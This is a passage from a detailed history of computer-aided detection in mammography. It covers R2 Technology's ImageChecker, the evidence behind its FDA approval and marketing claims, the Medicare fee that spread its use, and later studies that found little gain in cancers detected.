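Burhenne and her colleagues collected 1,083 cancers that screening had found at 13 American centres. AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000), an item on a radiology news site, reports that they came from a pool of nearly 300,000 screening mammograms. For 427 of the cancers, the researchers also had the woman's previous mammogram, which had not led to a diagnosis. They looked for the cancer on those earlier films, asked panels of radiologists to judge the ones where something was visible, and ran all the films through ImageChecker:

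| Earlier mammograms | Number | Share of 427 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 427 | 100% |
| Cancer visible in hindsight | 286 | 67% |
| Blinded panel judged that the woman should have been recalled | 115 | 27% |
| Judged to warrant recall and correctly marked by ImageChecker | 89 | 21% |

Koss and colleagues had tested PAPNET in the same way, by going back to the earlier smears of women who later had serious disease. Both studies could measure whether the program pointed to something people had missed, but they couldn't show what the first reader would have done about it at the time.

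Burhenne counted the 115 as misses and the 427 as successes, which gives the radiologists' sensitivity:

sensitivity = 427 / (427 + 115) = 79%

This is the FDA's "approximately 80 out of 100", and it depends on what counts as a miss. If every cancer visible in hindsight counted as a miss, sensitivity would be 427 / (427 + 286), or 60%. The calculation also leaves out interval cancers, because the collection held only cancers found by screening. Including them would lower the figure further.

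The gain from CAD then depends on three quantities:

extra cancers found = cancers missed × share that the program marks × share of those marks the radiologist acts on

Burhenne counted 115 cancers that had been missed on earlier films and found that CAD marked 89 of them, or 77%. Nobody measured how often radiologists would have acted on those marks, because none had read the earlier films with them. The paper concluded that CAD "could have potentially" cut the false-negative rate by 77%, which assumes that radiologists would have acted on every correct mark. In that case, all 89 cancers would have been found earlier, and sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 95%.

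The FDA's more cautious figure, "almost 88", fits the assumption that the program's marks help only with cancers radiologists overlooked. Of every 100 cancers, radiologists found 80 and missed 20, half of them through oversight. Marking 77% of those ten would add 7.7, for a total of 87.7. The FDA did not give its calculation in the announcement, but the match is close. Even this estimate assumes that radiologists will recall every woman whose overlooked cancer the program marks.

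Recognizing a correct mark is difficult for a radiologist who has just judged the same films normal. If one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the radiologist missed, and each woman has about two false marks, the radiologist sees roughly 2,600 false marks for every missed cancer the program correctly marks. Later experiments, described below, tested how often readers act on these marks.

At the Elizabeth Wende Breast Clinic in Rochester, New York, Stamatia Destounis and colleagues concluded that radiologists would have detected an additional 16% of cancers if they had acted on the areas that CAD marked for them, CancerNetwork reports.

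Burhenne also reported that CAD did not raise the recall rate. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before ImageChecker was installed and 7.6% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Burhenne therefore claimed that CAD would reduce missed cancers "without an increase in the recall rate". But the claim about missed cancers was based on old films that no radiologist had read with the marks, while the recall rates came from clinics where the study did not report how many cancers the marks helped find. The recall rate would also have stayed the same if radiologists rarely acted on the marks.

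The FDA's approval data probably came largely from this same collection of cancers. Diagnostic Imaging reports that R2 tested version 2.2 of the software on data from the trials behind the 1998 approval, and that it marked 98% of calcifications and 86% of masses. CancerNetwork gives the same percentages for 406 calcifications and 677 masses, which add up to 1,083, the number of cancers in Burhenne's paper. R2 was thus testing successive versions on the same films. Engineers who keep the changes that score best on one set of films tend to overestimate the software's accuracy, even if they never train the network on those films. The workshop's participants had raised a related problem in 1996.

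The FDA approved the protocol for a further study of ImageChecker in February 1999, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*. The agency's rules about readers became more explicit in 2020, when it moved such devices into a less strict class and required makers to show that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces the text of that requirement. Marking old films would not be enough to meet it.

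Some radiologists were doubtful from the beginning. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging in 1998 that ImageChecker was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He wondered whether his colleagues would pay $179,500 plus running costs for it. R2 could afford to wait for them to buy it because it had raised $11 million privately in May, mostly from GE, which planned to build ImageChecker into its digital mammography machines. Unlike PAPNET's maker, R2 called off its plans to sell shares to the public.

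### From 12,800 to 20,500

R2 advertised ImageChecker by the number of additional cancers it could find for every 100,000 that screening already detected. The number grew quickly:

| Date | Claim | Extra cancers per 100 already detected |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | FDA: detection rises from 80 to almost 88 of 100 cancers | about 10 |
| June 1999 | 12,800 more per 100,000 | 12.8 |
| With version 2.2 | 14,200 more per 100,000 | 14.2 |
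| March 2001 | up to 20,500 more per 100,000 | up to 20.5 |
| October 2002 | at least 33.6% fewer missed cancers | at least 8 |
| 2008 | up to 23.4% of cancers found earlier, in women screened 9 to 24 months before | up to 23.4 |

The 12,800 probably comes from R2's own research figures. In 1998 the company said that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those, and 85% of 15% is 12.75%. R2 said the number rose to 14,200 because version 2.2 marked more cancers.

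The next jump, to the 20,500 that R2 gave in AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001), seems to come from a change in the company's calculation. Better software cannot easily explain it, because version 2.2 already marked nearly all the calcifications, and Diagnostic Imaging described its sensitivity as about as high as R2 could take it. Burhenne's 89 marked cancers are 20.8% of 427, very close to the new figure. In May 2000, the month her paper appeared, the FDA approved a change in ImageChecker's labelling "with respect to efficacy", according to beudamed's *P970058 S007*.

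Using 427 as the base favours the product because it counts only women with an earlier film to re-examine. CAD could not have found a cancer a year earlier in a woman who was not screened then. The same 89 cancers are only 8% of the 1,083 that the researchers collected, though that figure is too low for women who were screened regularly, since some of the other women may have had earlier films that the centres could not supply. By 2008 Hologic stated the restriction openly, limiting its claim of 23.4% to women who had been screened 9 to 24 months before. That percentage matches 100 out of 427, which suggests that newer software had marked 11 more of the same cancers on the earlier films.

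The claim that the FDA approved in 2002, reported in AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002), has the largest percentage in the table but the smallest gain, because it measures the reduction in missed cancers. If radiologists miss 20 cancers for every 80 they find, cutting the misses by 33.6% means finding about seven more, which raises the number found by about 8%. A buyer who compared 33.6% with the earlier 20.5% would have wrongly concluded that the 2002 gain was bigger.

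None of these projections was about cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected. Screening had found all 427 of Burhenne's cancers by the next mammogram, so CAD could only have brought the diagnosis forward. Suppose that 100 new cancers become visible each year, and that radiologists find 80 at once and the other 20 a year later. They find 100 a year in all. If CAD raises the number found at once to 88, the count changes like this:

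| Year | New cancers found at once | Left over from the year before | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAD | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| First year with CAD | 88 | 20 | 108 |
| Later years | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The total rises once and then returns to where it was, so R2's projection of another 12,800 cancers "each year", as Hardin reported it, could not hold every year. The lasting effect is that eight women in every 100 learn of their cancer a year sooner. That may be a real benefit, particularly if the cancer is growing fast, but it raises the number of cancers found only in the first year.

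### Plano, Texas

In November 2000, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, Timothy Freer, who directed the Women's Diagnostic and Breast Health Center in Plano, Texas, reported the first large study of ImageChecker in use on patients. He and Ulissey published it in 2001. Over one year, 12,860 women came for screening, and one of two experienced breast radiologists read each woman's films. The radiologist first reached a decision without ImageChecker's marks, then immediately displayed them and looked again at each marked place.

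Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* gives the main results:

| | Radiologist alone | After looking at the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 41 | 49 |
| Early-stage cancers (stage 0 or I) | 30 (73%) | 38 (78%) |
| Women recalled | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 38% | 38% |

The eight additional cancers were all early-stage. Freer said that no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate by 20% at once.

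The marks added a reasonable number of false alarms. They led to about 154 more recalls, or 19 for each additional cancer, compared with about 20 per cancer from the radiologists' own readings. They also led to about 20 more biopsies. This study is better evidence than Burhenne's because working radiologists saw real patients and had to choose which marks to believe.

The two radiologists rejected 97.4% of ImageChecker's marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology. They saw about 36,000 marks during the year, based on the average of 2.8 per woman reported in AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography*. The review also concludes that ImageChecker and the radiologists were about equally accurate, because ImageChecker marked 40 of the 49 cancers and the radiologists found 41. That comparison ignores false alarms. The radiologists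 picked out about 840 women to find their 41 cancers, while ImageChecker averaged nearly three marks for every woman screened.

The absence of a mark did not rule out cancer either. ImageChecker failed to mark nine of the 41 cancers (22%) that the radiologists found on their own. If the radiologists had looked only where the software placed marks, those nine women might have been told their mammograms were normal.

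The study compared two stages of the same reading, by the same radiologist on the same films, with no separate control group. Differences between patients or between radiologists therefore could not distort the result. But the number of cancers detected could only go up at the second stage, because the first decision had already been counted. The result depends on whether the radiologists read the films at the first stage as they would have without CAD.

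Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago, where much of the software originated, raised this problem at the meeting. He suggested that the radiologists might have tended to overlook calcifications because they knew CAD was good at finding them. Calcifications made up 49% of what CAD located and only 17% of what the radiologists found alone. These figures are consistent with his suggestion, but also with the software being better than people at finding small specks.

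Even a small effect would have mattered. If the radiologists had found 45 cancers in a clinic without CAD, the gain would have been four on 45, or 9%, instead of eight on 41, or 20%. The bias could also have gone the other way. Radiologists who know that a computer will check their work, and that colleagues will read the results, may search harder than usual, as the cytotechnologists in Sydney seemed to do when PAPNET was checking their negative smears. The first-stage count would then be too high and the true gain larger. Comparing two groups of women, one whose mammograms were read with CAD and one whose mammograms were read without it, would have settled the matter, as long as neither reading influenced the other.

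The second stage added both the marks and another look at the films, and the second look might have caught some cancers without the marks. The Sydney study of PAPNET had the same weakness, because nobody rescreened the same slides by hand. Radiologists could have controlled for the second look by re-examining an equal number of places chosen without the program.

The numbers are also small. Eight extra cancers on 41 is an increase of 19.5%, but allowing for chance alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Some of the gain may also have been the one-time rise that comes when a clinic first uses CAD. In Plano, 73% of the women had been screened within the previous 13 months, so some of the eight cancers may have been visible but missed the year before. The study also could not measure how many cancers both the radiologist and the program missed, because that would have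 required following up the women with normal results.

Freer said that other centres would have to show whether they could duplicate the results, and he hoped for a much larger study at several institutions. AuntMinnie reported R2's 500th sale in July 2002, less than two years after his talk. *Screening mammograms* (2006), a later prospective study of 21,349 mammograms, also found eight additional cancers with CAD, but radiologists had found 105 on their own, so the gain was 7.6%. Levman (2013) later reviewed the clinical studies of mammography CAD to assess how each had measured its gain in sensitivity, a question the design of the Plano study had left open.

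## Medicare payment and the spread of mammography CAD

On 15 December 2000, a few weeks after Timothy Freer reported the Plano results, Congress ordered Medicare to pay extra for mammograms read with CAD. At the time, R2 had installed about 200 ImageChecker systems in the United States. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

### How the fee got into law

The CAD fee came out of a campaign for digital mammography, which records the X-ray image electronically instead of on film. In 2000 a digital machine cost more than $350,000 and a film machine about $75,000, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Unproven for older women, digital mammography saps Medicare dollars*. Clinics had little reason to buy a digital machine if insurers paid the same for either kind of image.

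After GE demonstrated its machine near the Capitol, Clay Shaw, a Florida Republican on a House committee that oversees Medicare, introduced a bill to have Medicare pay $130 for a digital mammogram. In September he introduced another that would raise the payment to $155, and Spencer Abraham of Michigan introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Medicare's limit for an ordinary screening mammogram was about to rise to $69.23. GE's political fund gave Shaw $5,000 and Abraham $9,000 in that election cycle, up from $1,500 and $1,000 in the one before. Shaw denied that the donations had influenced him, and GE denied any connection between them and the bills.

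Fischer Imaging, which was developing its own digital machine, and the Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patients' charity, also backed the higher payment, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. The American College of Radiology opposed it, although some of its members stood to earn more. The college's chairman, Harvey Neiman, told the House that if the provision passed, "corporate interests, rather than scientific study, would be allowed to determine medical appropriateness". The college also worried that the money would come out of payments for film mammography, which many clinics already provided at a loss.

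Shaw's bills did not pass on their own, but Congress put a version of them into a large Medicare bill, which it attached to a year-end spending act. Chaikind, Tilson and colleagues (2001) put the cost of the Medicare provisions at $32.3 billion over five years, about two thirds of it for hospitals and private health plans, in the Congressional Research Service report *Medicare Provisions in the Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection*. The CAD fee was a very small part of this. Section 104 raised the payment for digital mammograms and added $15 for any technology that digitises a film mammogram and then uses software to look for suspicious areas. ImageChecker was the only approved product that fitted this description, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*.

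The lobbying for the $15 payment is less well documented than the lobbying for the digital premium. But Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues concluded that CAD manufacturers had considered Medicare coverage critical to early sales and had lobbied Congress for it, according to a news report on their 2010 study in Health Imaging's *AIM*. GE had an interest in both payments because it was also the main investor in R2's 1998 funding round. Members of Congress had their own reasons to agree. "You don't vote against breasts," Gerald Kolb, a long-time industry insider, told the Center for Public Integrity.

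Congress had little evidence to go on. The FDA's approval and Burhenne's projection both relied largely on old films, and Freer had just given a talk about one clinic. None of these compared women screened with CAD and women screened without it. Congress also had no independent body to assess the evidence, because it had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

The agency that runs Medicare normally sets its fees, but Congress wrote this one into the statute. Fischer's chief executive preferred legislation because the agency might take longer and offer less. The agency might not have been stricter about evidence, though. A spokeswoman later told the Center for Public Integrity that the agency sets prices by the resources a test requires, without judging how well the test works.

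### What the fee was worth to a clinic

Payment began on 1 April 2001. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from the agency that then ran Medicare, created the billing code G0203 for a screening mammogram with CAD. For the rest of that year, Medicare paid the lowest of three amounts:

- the clinic's actual charge
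- the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram, the kind a woman has when a symptom or a screening result needs investigating
- the screening limit plus the new fee, or $69.23 + $15 = $84.23

The diagnostic rate averaged about $81, so in a typical area the extra payment was closer to $12 than to $15. The same rule applied to diagnostic mammograms with CAD, so clinics could earn nothing extra by using CAD for them.

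From January 2002, Medicare paid for screening CAD through a separate code, 76085, which clinics added to the bill for the mammogram. The fee totalled $17.74 that year and rose to $19.13 in March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of the $19.13, $15.82 was for equipment and staff and $3.31 was for the radiologist's review of the marks. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) summarises a study in which five radiologists spent an average of 23 seconds longer on a case when they used CAD.

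At a fee of $19.13 a woman, about 9,400 mammograms would cover ImageChecker's 1998 list price of $179,500, leaving aside running costs. A clinic the size of the one in Plano, which screened 12,860 women in a year, could have recovered the price in about nine months, and a clinic with 3,000 women a year in just over three years. After that, most of the fee was profit, and a clinic that owned the machine had a financial reason to use it for every woman whose insurer paid.

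### From a few per cent to most mammograms

CAD spread quickly once Medicare was paying for it:

| Year | ImageChecker systems | Share of Medicare screening mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 210 (early in the year) | 4–5% |
| 2002 | more than 400 (April) | – |
| 2003 | 1,000 (September) | 27% |
| 2004 | – | about 40% |
| 2006 | 2,500 (April) | 61% |
| 2008 | – | 74% |
| 2009 | – | 80% |

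The early counts of systems come from AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*, whose count includes ten in Europe, and *R2 passes three-million mark* (2002). The shares come from several studies of Medicare claims. The 74% is from *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) by Rao and colleagues, who found that the number of screening mammograms with CAD rose by 91% between 2004 and 2008, while the total number of screening mammograms rose by about 2%. That puts the 2004 share at about 40%. The 80% for 2009 is from a later study by Fenton's group, reported in AJMC's *Computer-Aided Mammograms Increase Medicare Cost-Burden* (2014).

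One study gives a much lower figure, 33% in 2008–2009. It followed Medicare enrollees and probably included women who had no mammogram in the denominator. If 40% of the women were screened and 80% of those had CAD used on their mammograms, the figure would be about 32%.

A telephone survey found that 92% of American digital mammography practices used CAD in 2016, barely more than the 91% in 2008. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) gives the 92% as the share of screening mammograms on which radiologists used CAD, but the survey counted any practice that used CAD at all.

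Fenton estimated that Medicare spent about $19.5 million on CAD in 2003, and Rao estimated that it spent $33.7 million on screening CAD in 2008. The widely quoted total of more than $400 million a year comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) and includes spending by private insurers. If CAD was used on nine in ten of the nearly 40 million mammograms Americans had each year, $400 million comes to about $11 per mammogram read with CAD. This is plausible, because by then Medicare paid about $7 and private insurers paid more than $20.

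Private insurers therefore probably paid most of the cost. Congress's decision applied only to Medicare, but Medicare's rates tend to influence what private insurers pay.

### Payment, digital machines and other causes

R2 placed about 210 systems in the nearly three years before Medicare began paying and about as many again in the following year or so, which suggests that payment mattered a great deal. But Freer's results appeared in a journal in 2001, the year payment began, so it is unclear from the timing whether clinics were responding to the money or to the prospect of finding 20% more cancers.

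In a survey of 257 radiologists summarised by Masud and colleagues, 74% thought that having a second radiologist read the films improved cancer detection, and 55% thought that CAD did. Yet more than 75% used CAD on at least some screening mammograms, while 72% never used a second radiologist. Insurers paid for CAD but not for the second radiologist. CAD also took less time, so payment was not the only difference between the two.

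Private offices used CAD on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2008, and hospitals used it on 70%. Radiologists who own their equipment keep both parts of the fee, which could explain the gap, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence that payment affected CAD use.

When Fenton's 2010 study appeared, people in the field disagreed about why practices had adopted CAD. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) quotes Jim Culley, Hologic's marketing director, who was not surprised "that reimbursement drives behavior". Carol Lee, a New York radiologist who led the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, could not imagine a practice adopting a technology solely to make extra money. Both may be right, since many radiologists believed that CAD helped them, but their practices still had to cover the cost of the machine.

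Digital mammography is the main rival explanation for the spread of CAD, because it made CAD much easier to add. Digital images need no scanning, so CAD became a software option on a workstation that the clinic was buying anyway. Culley said customers ordered it with more than 90% of Hologic's diagnostic workstations. Digital machines spread quickly after a trial of almost 50,000 women found in October 2005 that they detected more cancers in younger women and those with dense breasts. Competition also pushed clinics to switch. One in Plano spent about $1.5 million on switching after a Dallas hospital advertised its digital machine on a billboard and patients began to leave.

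Digital machines came too late to explain the first years of CAD's growth. They accounted for only 10% of Medicare's mammography claims in 2005, but CAD was already used on 40% of screening mammograms in 2004. Most early CAD must therefore have been used on film, where the clinic had to buy and run a separate digitiser. CAD also remained common on film, even as clinics made fewer film mammograms. Digital machines accounted for 53% of claims in 2008, so even if every digital mammogram had CAD, about 45% of film mammograms must have had it too for CAD's overall share to reach 74%. The fee seems to have started the spread of CAD, and digital machines then helped it reach almost every clinic.

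### R2's business

R2 had placed only about six systems, all outside the United States, when it cancelled its initial public offering in 1998. It then relied on private investors, most of whom had a commercial interest in its software. Kodak, which planned to build the software into its own digital X-ray systems, bought a stake in November 2000. R2 raised another $16 million in venture capital around the end of the year, within about two weeks of Congress's vote.

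The FDA extended ImageChecker's approval to diagnostic mammograms in 2001 and to GE's digital machine in 2002, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD enters digital mammography*. R2 signed a deal with Hologic in 2003 and also supplied Siemens. These agreements let R2, a small company, sell through the sales forces of the X-ray machine makers.

Paying customers also attracted competitors. In 2002 R2 sued a rival developer, Intelligent Systems Software, for patent infringement. That September it also sued the makers of the Second Look system over three patents, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 sues CADx, Qualia* (2002). iCAD, formed when Intelligent Systems Software merged with another company, responded in mid-2003 with its own suit, accusing R2 of deliberately infringing a 1993 patent on a method of searching mammograms for masses and calcifications. R2's chief executive called the suit a "diversionary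 tactic", Diagnostic Imaging reported. The two companies reached a settlement that September that included a payment.

In April 2006 Hologic agreed to buy R2 for $220 million in stock, and completed the purchase in July. Diagnostic Imaging's *Hologic bids $220 million for CAD pioneer* (2006) divides R2's 2005 revenue of $45 million into three roughly equal parts: software for makers of digital machines, ImageChecker workstations for film, and service contracts. Hologic estimated the market for mammography CAD at about $100 million, so R2 had nearly half of it.

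R2's revenue had not grown since 2004, although CAD's share of mammograms was rising fast. R2 earned money from selling and servicing systems, while clinics kept the fee for each woman. Hologic expected better margins as sales moved from workstations to software for digital machines. When it announced the deal, it also warned investors that a change in payment policy could reduce demand for CAD (Hologic, 2006).

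### The end of the separate fee

The strongest call for such a change came in September 2015, when Lehman and colleagues reported that CAD had not improved the accuracy of digital screening in a study of 323,973 women. In an accompanying editorial, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). Because the payment came from a statute, he appealed to Congress. Diana Buist, who co-wrote the study, told the Los Angeles Times that CAD had taken off "without adequate analysis of the harms and benefits" (*High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows*, 2015).

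New billing codes introduced in 2017 counted any use of CAD as part of the mammogram, so clinics were no longer paid more for using it. This did not necessarily save the $400 million, because a combined price can include the cost of CAD even for clinics that never use it. Clinics that already had the software also had little reason to remove it, since using it required little beyond the radiologist's time.

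The 2021 review *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* considered it highly unlikely that radiologists would receive similar extra payments for newer AI tools. Low pay for reading mammograms was a problem in 2000, but Congress set the original CAD fee, and the radiologists' own college objected to the provision. The review instead described the fee as the Medicare agency's response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms for low pay.

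### Two second readers at the same price

PAPNET and ImageChecker cost about the same per woman. PAPNET's maker charged the laboratory $18 a slide, and most patients paid for the test themselves, whereas Medicare paid the clinic up to $19 for each mammogram with CAD.

Before Medicare paid for CAD, PAPNET and R2's CAD system had spread to a similar extent. At the end of PAPNET's first year on sale, 201 American laboratories offered it, while R2 took nearly three years to install about 200 systems. Laboratories could offer PAPNET without buying a machine, so these counts are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that radiologists were keener on CAD than laboratories were on PAPNET.

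CAD was not clearly better value than PAPNET either. In an editorial on Fenton's 2010 study, Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, calculated from pooled estimates that CAD would find 50 more cancers among 100,000 screened women, but would also cause 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. At $19.13 a woman, those 50 cancers would cost about $38,000 each before any follow-up tests. PAPNET's best field result, from Sydney, works out at about $45,000 for each woman with a confirmed high-grade lesion. A cancer and a precancerous lesion are not equivalent, and later studies put CAD's gain lower, but this difference in cost cannot explain why CAD had wide insurance coverage and PAPNET did not.

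Payment also seems to have protected CAD from the effects of unfavorable research. A large study in 2007 linked CAD to many more abnormal results and biopsies without a significant gain in cancers found, yet the share of Medicare mammograms read with it rose from 61% in 2006 to 80% in 2009. PAPNET had no such protection when the armed forces study appeared in 1998, though its maker was already in trouble.

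The Pap smear is a third case. Medicare paid up to $37 for liquid-based smears such as ThinPrep and less than $15 for ordinary smears, and by 2008 the liquid tests made up more than 93% of its cervical screening claims. A large randomised trial published in 2009 found the liquid tests no better than ordinary smears at detecting cancer, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Coverage alone was not enough for a new technology to spread. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) pointed out that doctors must also find it useful and be able to recover its cost. A radiologist could check CAD's marks in seconds, while a laboratory had to mail out its slides and wait days for PAPNET's images.

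The same fee would have done much less for PAPNET. If Medicare had paid laboratories $19.13 for each PAPNET review, they would have had $1.13 left after the company's charge to pay a cytotechnologist to examine 128 images. R2's customers paid for the machine once, so each additional mammogram helped them recover its cost. To benefit as R2 did, Neuromedical Systems would have had to change how it charged as well as win coverage.

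## American studies of mammography CAD in everyday practice

Between 2004 and 2015, researchers published five large American comparisons of mammograms read with and without CAD. None found anything like the 20% increase in cancers detected that Freer had reported from Plano. All five were observational, meaning that clinics and radiologists had chosen whether to use the software and researchers compared the results afterwards. The researchers therefore had to separate the effect of CAD from differences between the women, the clinics and the years.

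### One practice in Pittsburgh, 2004

David Gur and his colleagues studied an academic radiology practice in Pittsburgh that had installed CAD. Its 24 radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms without the software and 59,139 with it:

| | Without CAD | With CAD | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, all 24 radiologists | 11.39% | 11.40% | +0.1% (−11 to 11) |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all 24 | 3.49 | 3.55 | +1.7% (−11 to 19) |
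| Women recalled, seven busiest | 11.62% | 11.05% | −4.9% (−21 to 4) |
| Cancers found per 1,000, seven busiest | 3.61 | 3.49 | −3.2% (−15 to 9) |

Recall and cancer detection rates barely changed, but the confidence interval for the change in cancer detection is wide. It includes the gain of about 10% implied by the FDA's 1998 announcement, and its upper end is just below the 19.5% gain reported from Plano. These rates also don't show how many cancers radiologists missed. However, these were the first mammograms the practice read with CAD, when a one-time rise in cancers found should have been easiest to see.

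Elmore and Carney (2004) wrote in an editorial in the same issue, *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, that the study showed how hard it is to move from the enriched tests behind FDA approval to real screening. Elmore called the result "a bit of a disappointment" in HealthDay's *Computers No Better at Detecting Breast Cancer*. She and Gur thought CAD might still help at centres where radiologists read fewer mammograms and had less experience.

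Supporters of CAD thought Gur's own data showed that benefit. Feig, Sickles and colleagues (2004) wrote to the journal about the study, and one of them, Michael Linver, argued in Diagnostic Imaging that CAD helps radiologists more if they read fewer mammograms. The magazine cited a separate analysis of the Pittsburgh data in which low-volume readers found nearly 20% more cancers with CAD, while high-volume readers found fewer. The magazine put the dividing line at 8,000 mammograms a year, but Gur's group had set it at 8,000 over three years, or about 2,700 a year.

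The gain among low-volume radiologists is based on very few cancers. For the two groups to average out at 1.7%, the seven busiest radiologists must have read about three quarters of the mammograms. The other 17 would then have found roughly 42 cancers without CAD and 53 with it. Counts that small are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to an 80% rise. By the same arithmetic, their recall rate was just under 11% without CAD and about 12% with it, so part of any gain probably came from calling back more women.

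### Seven clinics in three states, 2007

Joshua Fenton and his colleagues had more data and could count missed cancers, because they used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammograms to cancer registries. Their study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007, covered 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. The registries listed 2,351 cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during the study and used it for an average of 18 months.

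| (95% intervals in brackets) | Clinics that never used CAD | Seven clinics before CAD | Seven clinics after CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% (81.9–85.4) | 80.4% (76.3–84.0) | 84.0% (77.3–89.4) |
| Specificity | 89.2% (89.1–89.3) | 90.2% (90.0–90.4) | 87.2% (86.8–87.5) |
| Women recalled | 11.2% (11.1–11.4) | 10.1% (9.9–10.3) | 13.2% (12.8–13.6) |
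| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 (13.8–14.8) | 14.7 (13.9–15.5) | 17.6 (16.2–19.2) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 (4.46–4.94) | 4.15 (3.72–4.60) | 4.20 (3.51–4.98) |

After the seven clinics began using CAD, their radiologists recalled 31 more of every 1,000 women screened. About three more per 1,000 had a biopsy, and the cancer detection rate hardly changed.

After CAD was introduced, the cancers found shifted toward ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers diagnosed, a change that only just reached statistical significance. It often shows up as calcifications, which ImageChecker marked more reliably than masses. Some of these lesions become invasive, and others would never cause harm. The detection rate for invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000, which could easily be due to chance.

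The rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could also be due to chance. Radiologists using CAD missed 25 of 156 cancers, and at their old rate they would have missed about 31, so the improvement amounts to about six women. Fenton's group nevertheless seems to have taken it at face value in estimating the harm done for each extra cancer detected. The National Cancer Institute's press release put that harm at 156 women falsely recalled and 14 biopsied unnecessarily. Multiplying the 3.6-point gain by the study's 5.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms reproduces these figures, giving 0.2 extra cancers for 31 extra recalls. But the detection rate rose by only 0.05 per 1,000. On that basis each extra cancer would have taken about 600 recalls, and the data are also compatible with no extra cancers at all.

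Fenton and his colleagues also reported that overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). This comparison is more open to confounding than the before-and-after one, because most of the readings without CAD came from clinics that never bought it. Women at those clinics were older, had denser breasts and had gone longer since their last mammogram, and their radiologists had more experience. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but unmeasured ones could still have affected the result.

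The women and radiologists at the seven clinics were much the same before and after the clinics adopted CAD. The clinics' recall rate had been unusually low and might have risen towards the average without CAD, but it rose well past the average, to 13.2%, compared with 11.2% at the clinics that never used CAD.

Ferris Hall, who wrote the journal's editorial, called it the most comprehensive analysis so far, according to the medical news site MDedge. He also recalled that it had taken two or three decades of controversy to prove that screening mammography itself saves lives. Others were less impressed. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, a commentary by engineers and radiologists in Texas, collected the main complaints:

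- Radiologists had used CAD on only 7% of the mammograms, which left too few cancers to show a benefit.
- Hall had pointed out that radiologists may need weeks or years to get used to CAD, and the study had not measured this.
- Radiologists easily recognise most false marks and dismiss them, so the marks do no harm.

The first complaint was fair, and Fenton's group had said much the same in their paper. But it applies to sensitivity, not to specificity, which the researchers could measure precisely from 31,030 women without cancer. The third complaint does not fit the specificity result, because specificity would not have dropped by three percentage points if radiologists had dismissed the false marks harmlessly.

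To check whether learning time explained the loss of specificity, the researchers had rerun the analysis without each clinic's first three months of CAD. The loss was, if anything, slightly larger, which rules out a few weeks of confusion as the cause. The analysis could not rule out a learning period of several years, because no clinic had used the software for much more than two.

Muralidhar and colleagues considered a 2008 study by Matthew Gromet a strong rebuttal. Gromet compared 118,808 mammograms, each read by one radiologist with CAD, with 112,413 that were each read by two radiologists. He reported that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. He had almost four times as many CAD readings as Fenton. But the two sets of films came from different women, and the results for a single reader without CAD presumably came from the first of the two radiologists,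 who knew that a colleague would look again. Nishikawa had raised a similar doubt about the first stage of the Plano study.

Also in 2008, Taylor and Potts combined ten studies of CAD in screening and found a significant rise in recalls but not in cancers detected. Radiologists still disagreed about the evidence. In 2009 the journal *Radiology* published an article by Robyn Birdwell arguing that most of it supported CAD and another by Liane Philpotts asking whether CAD could be detrimental.

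### More clinics and more years, 2011

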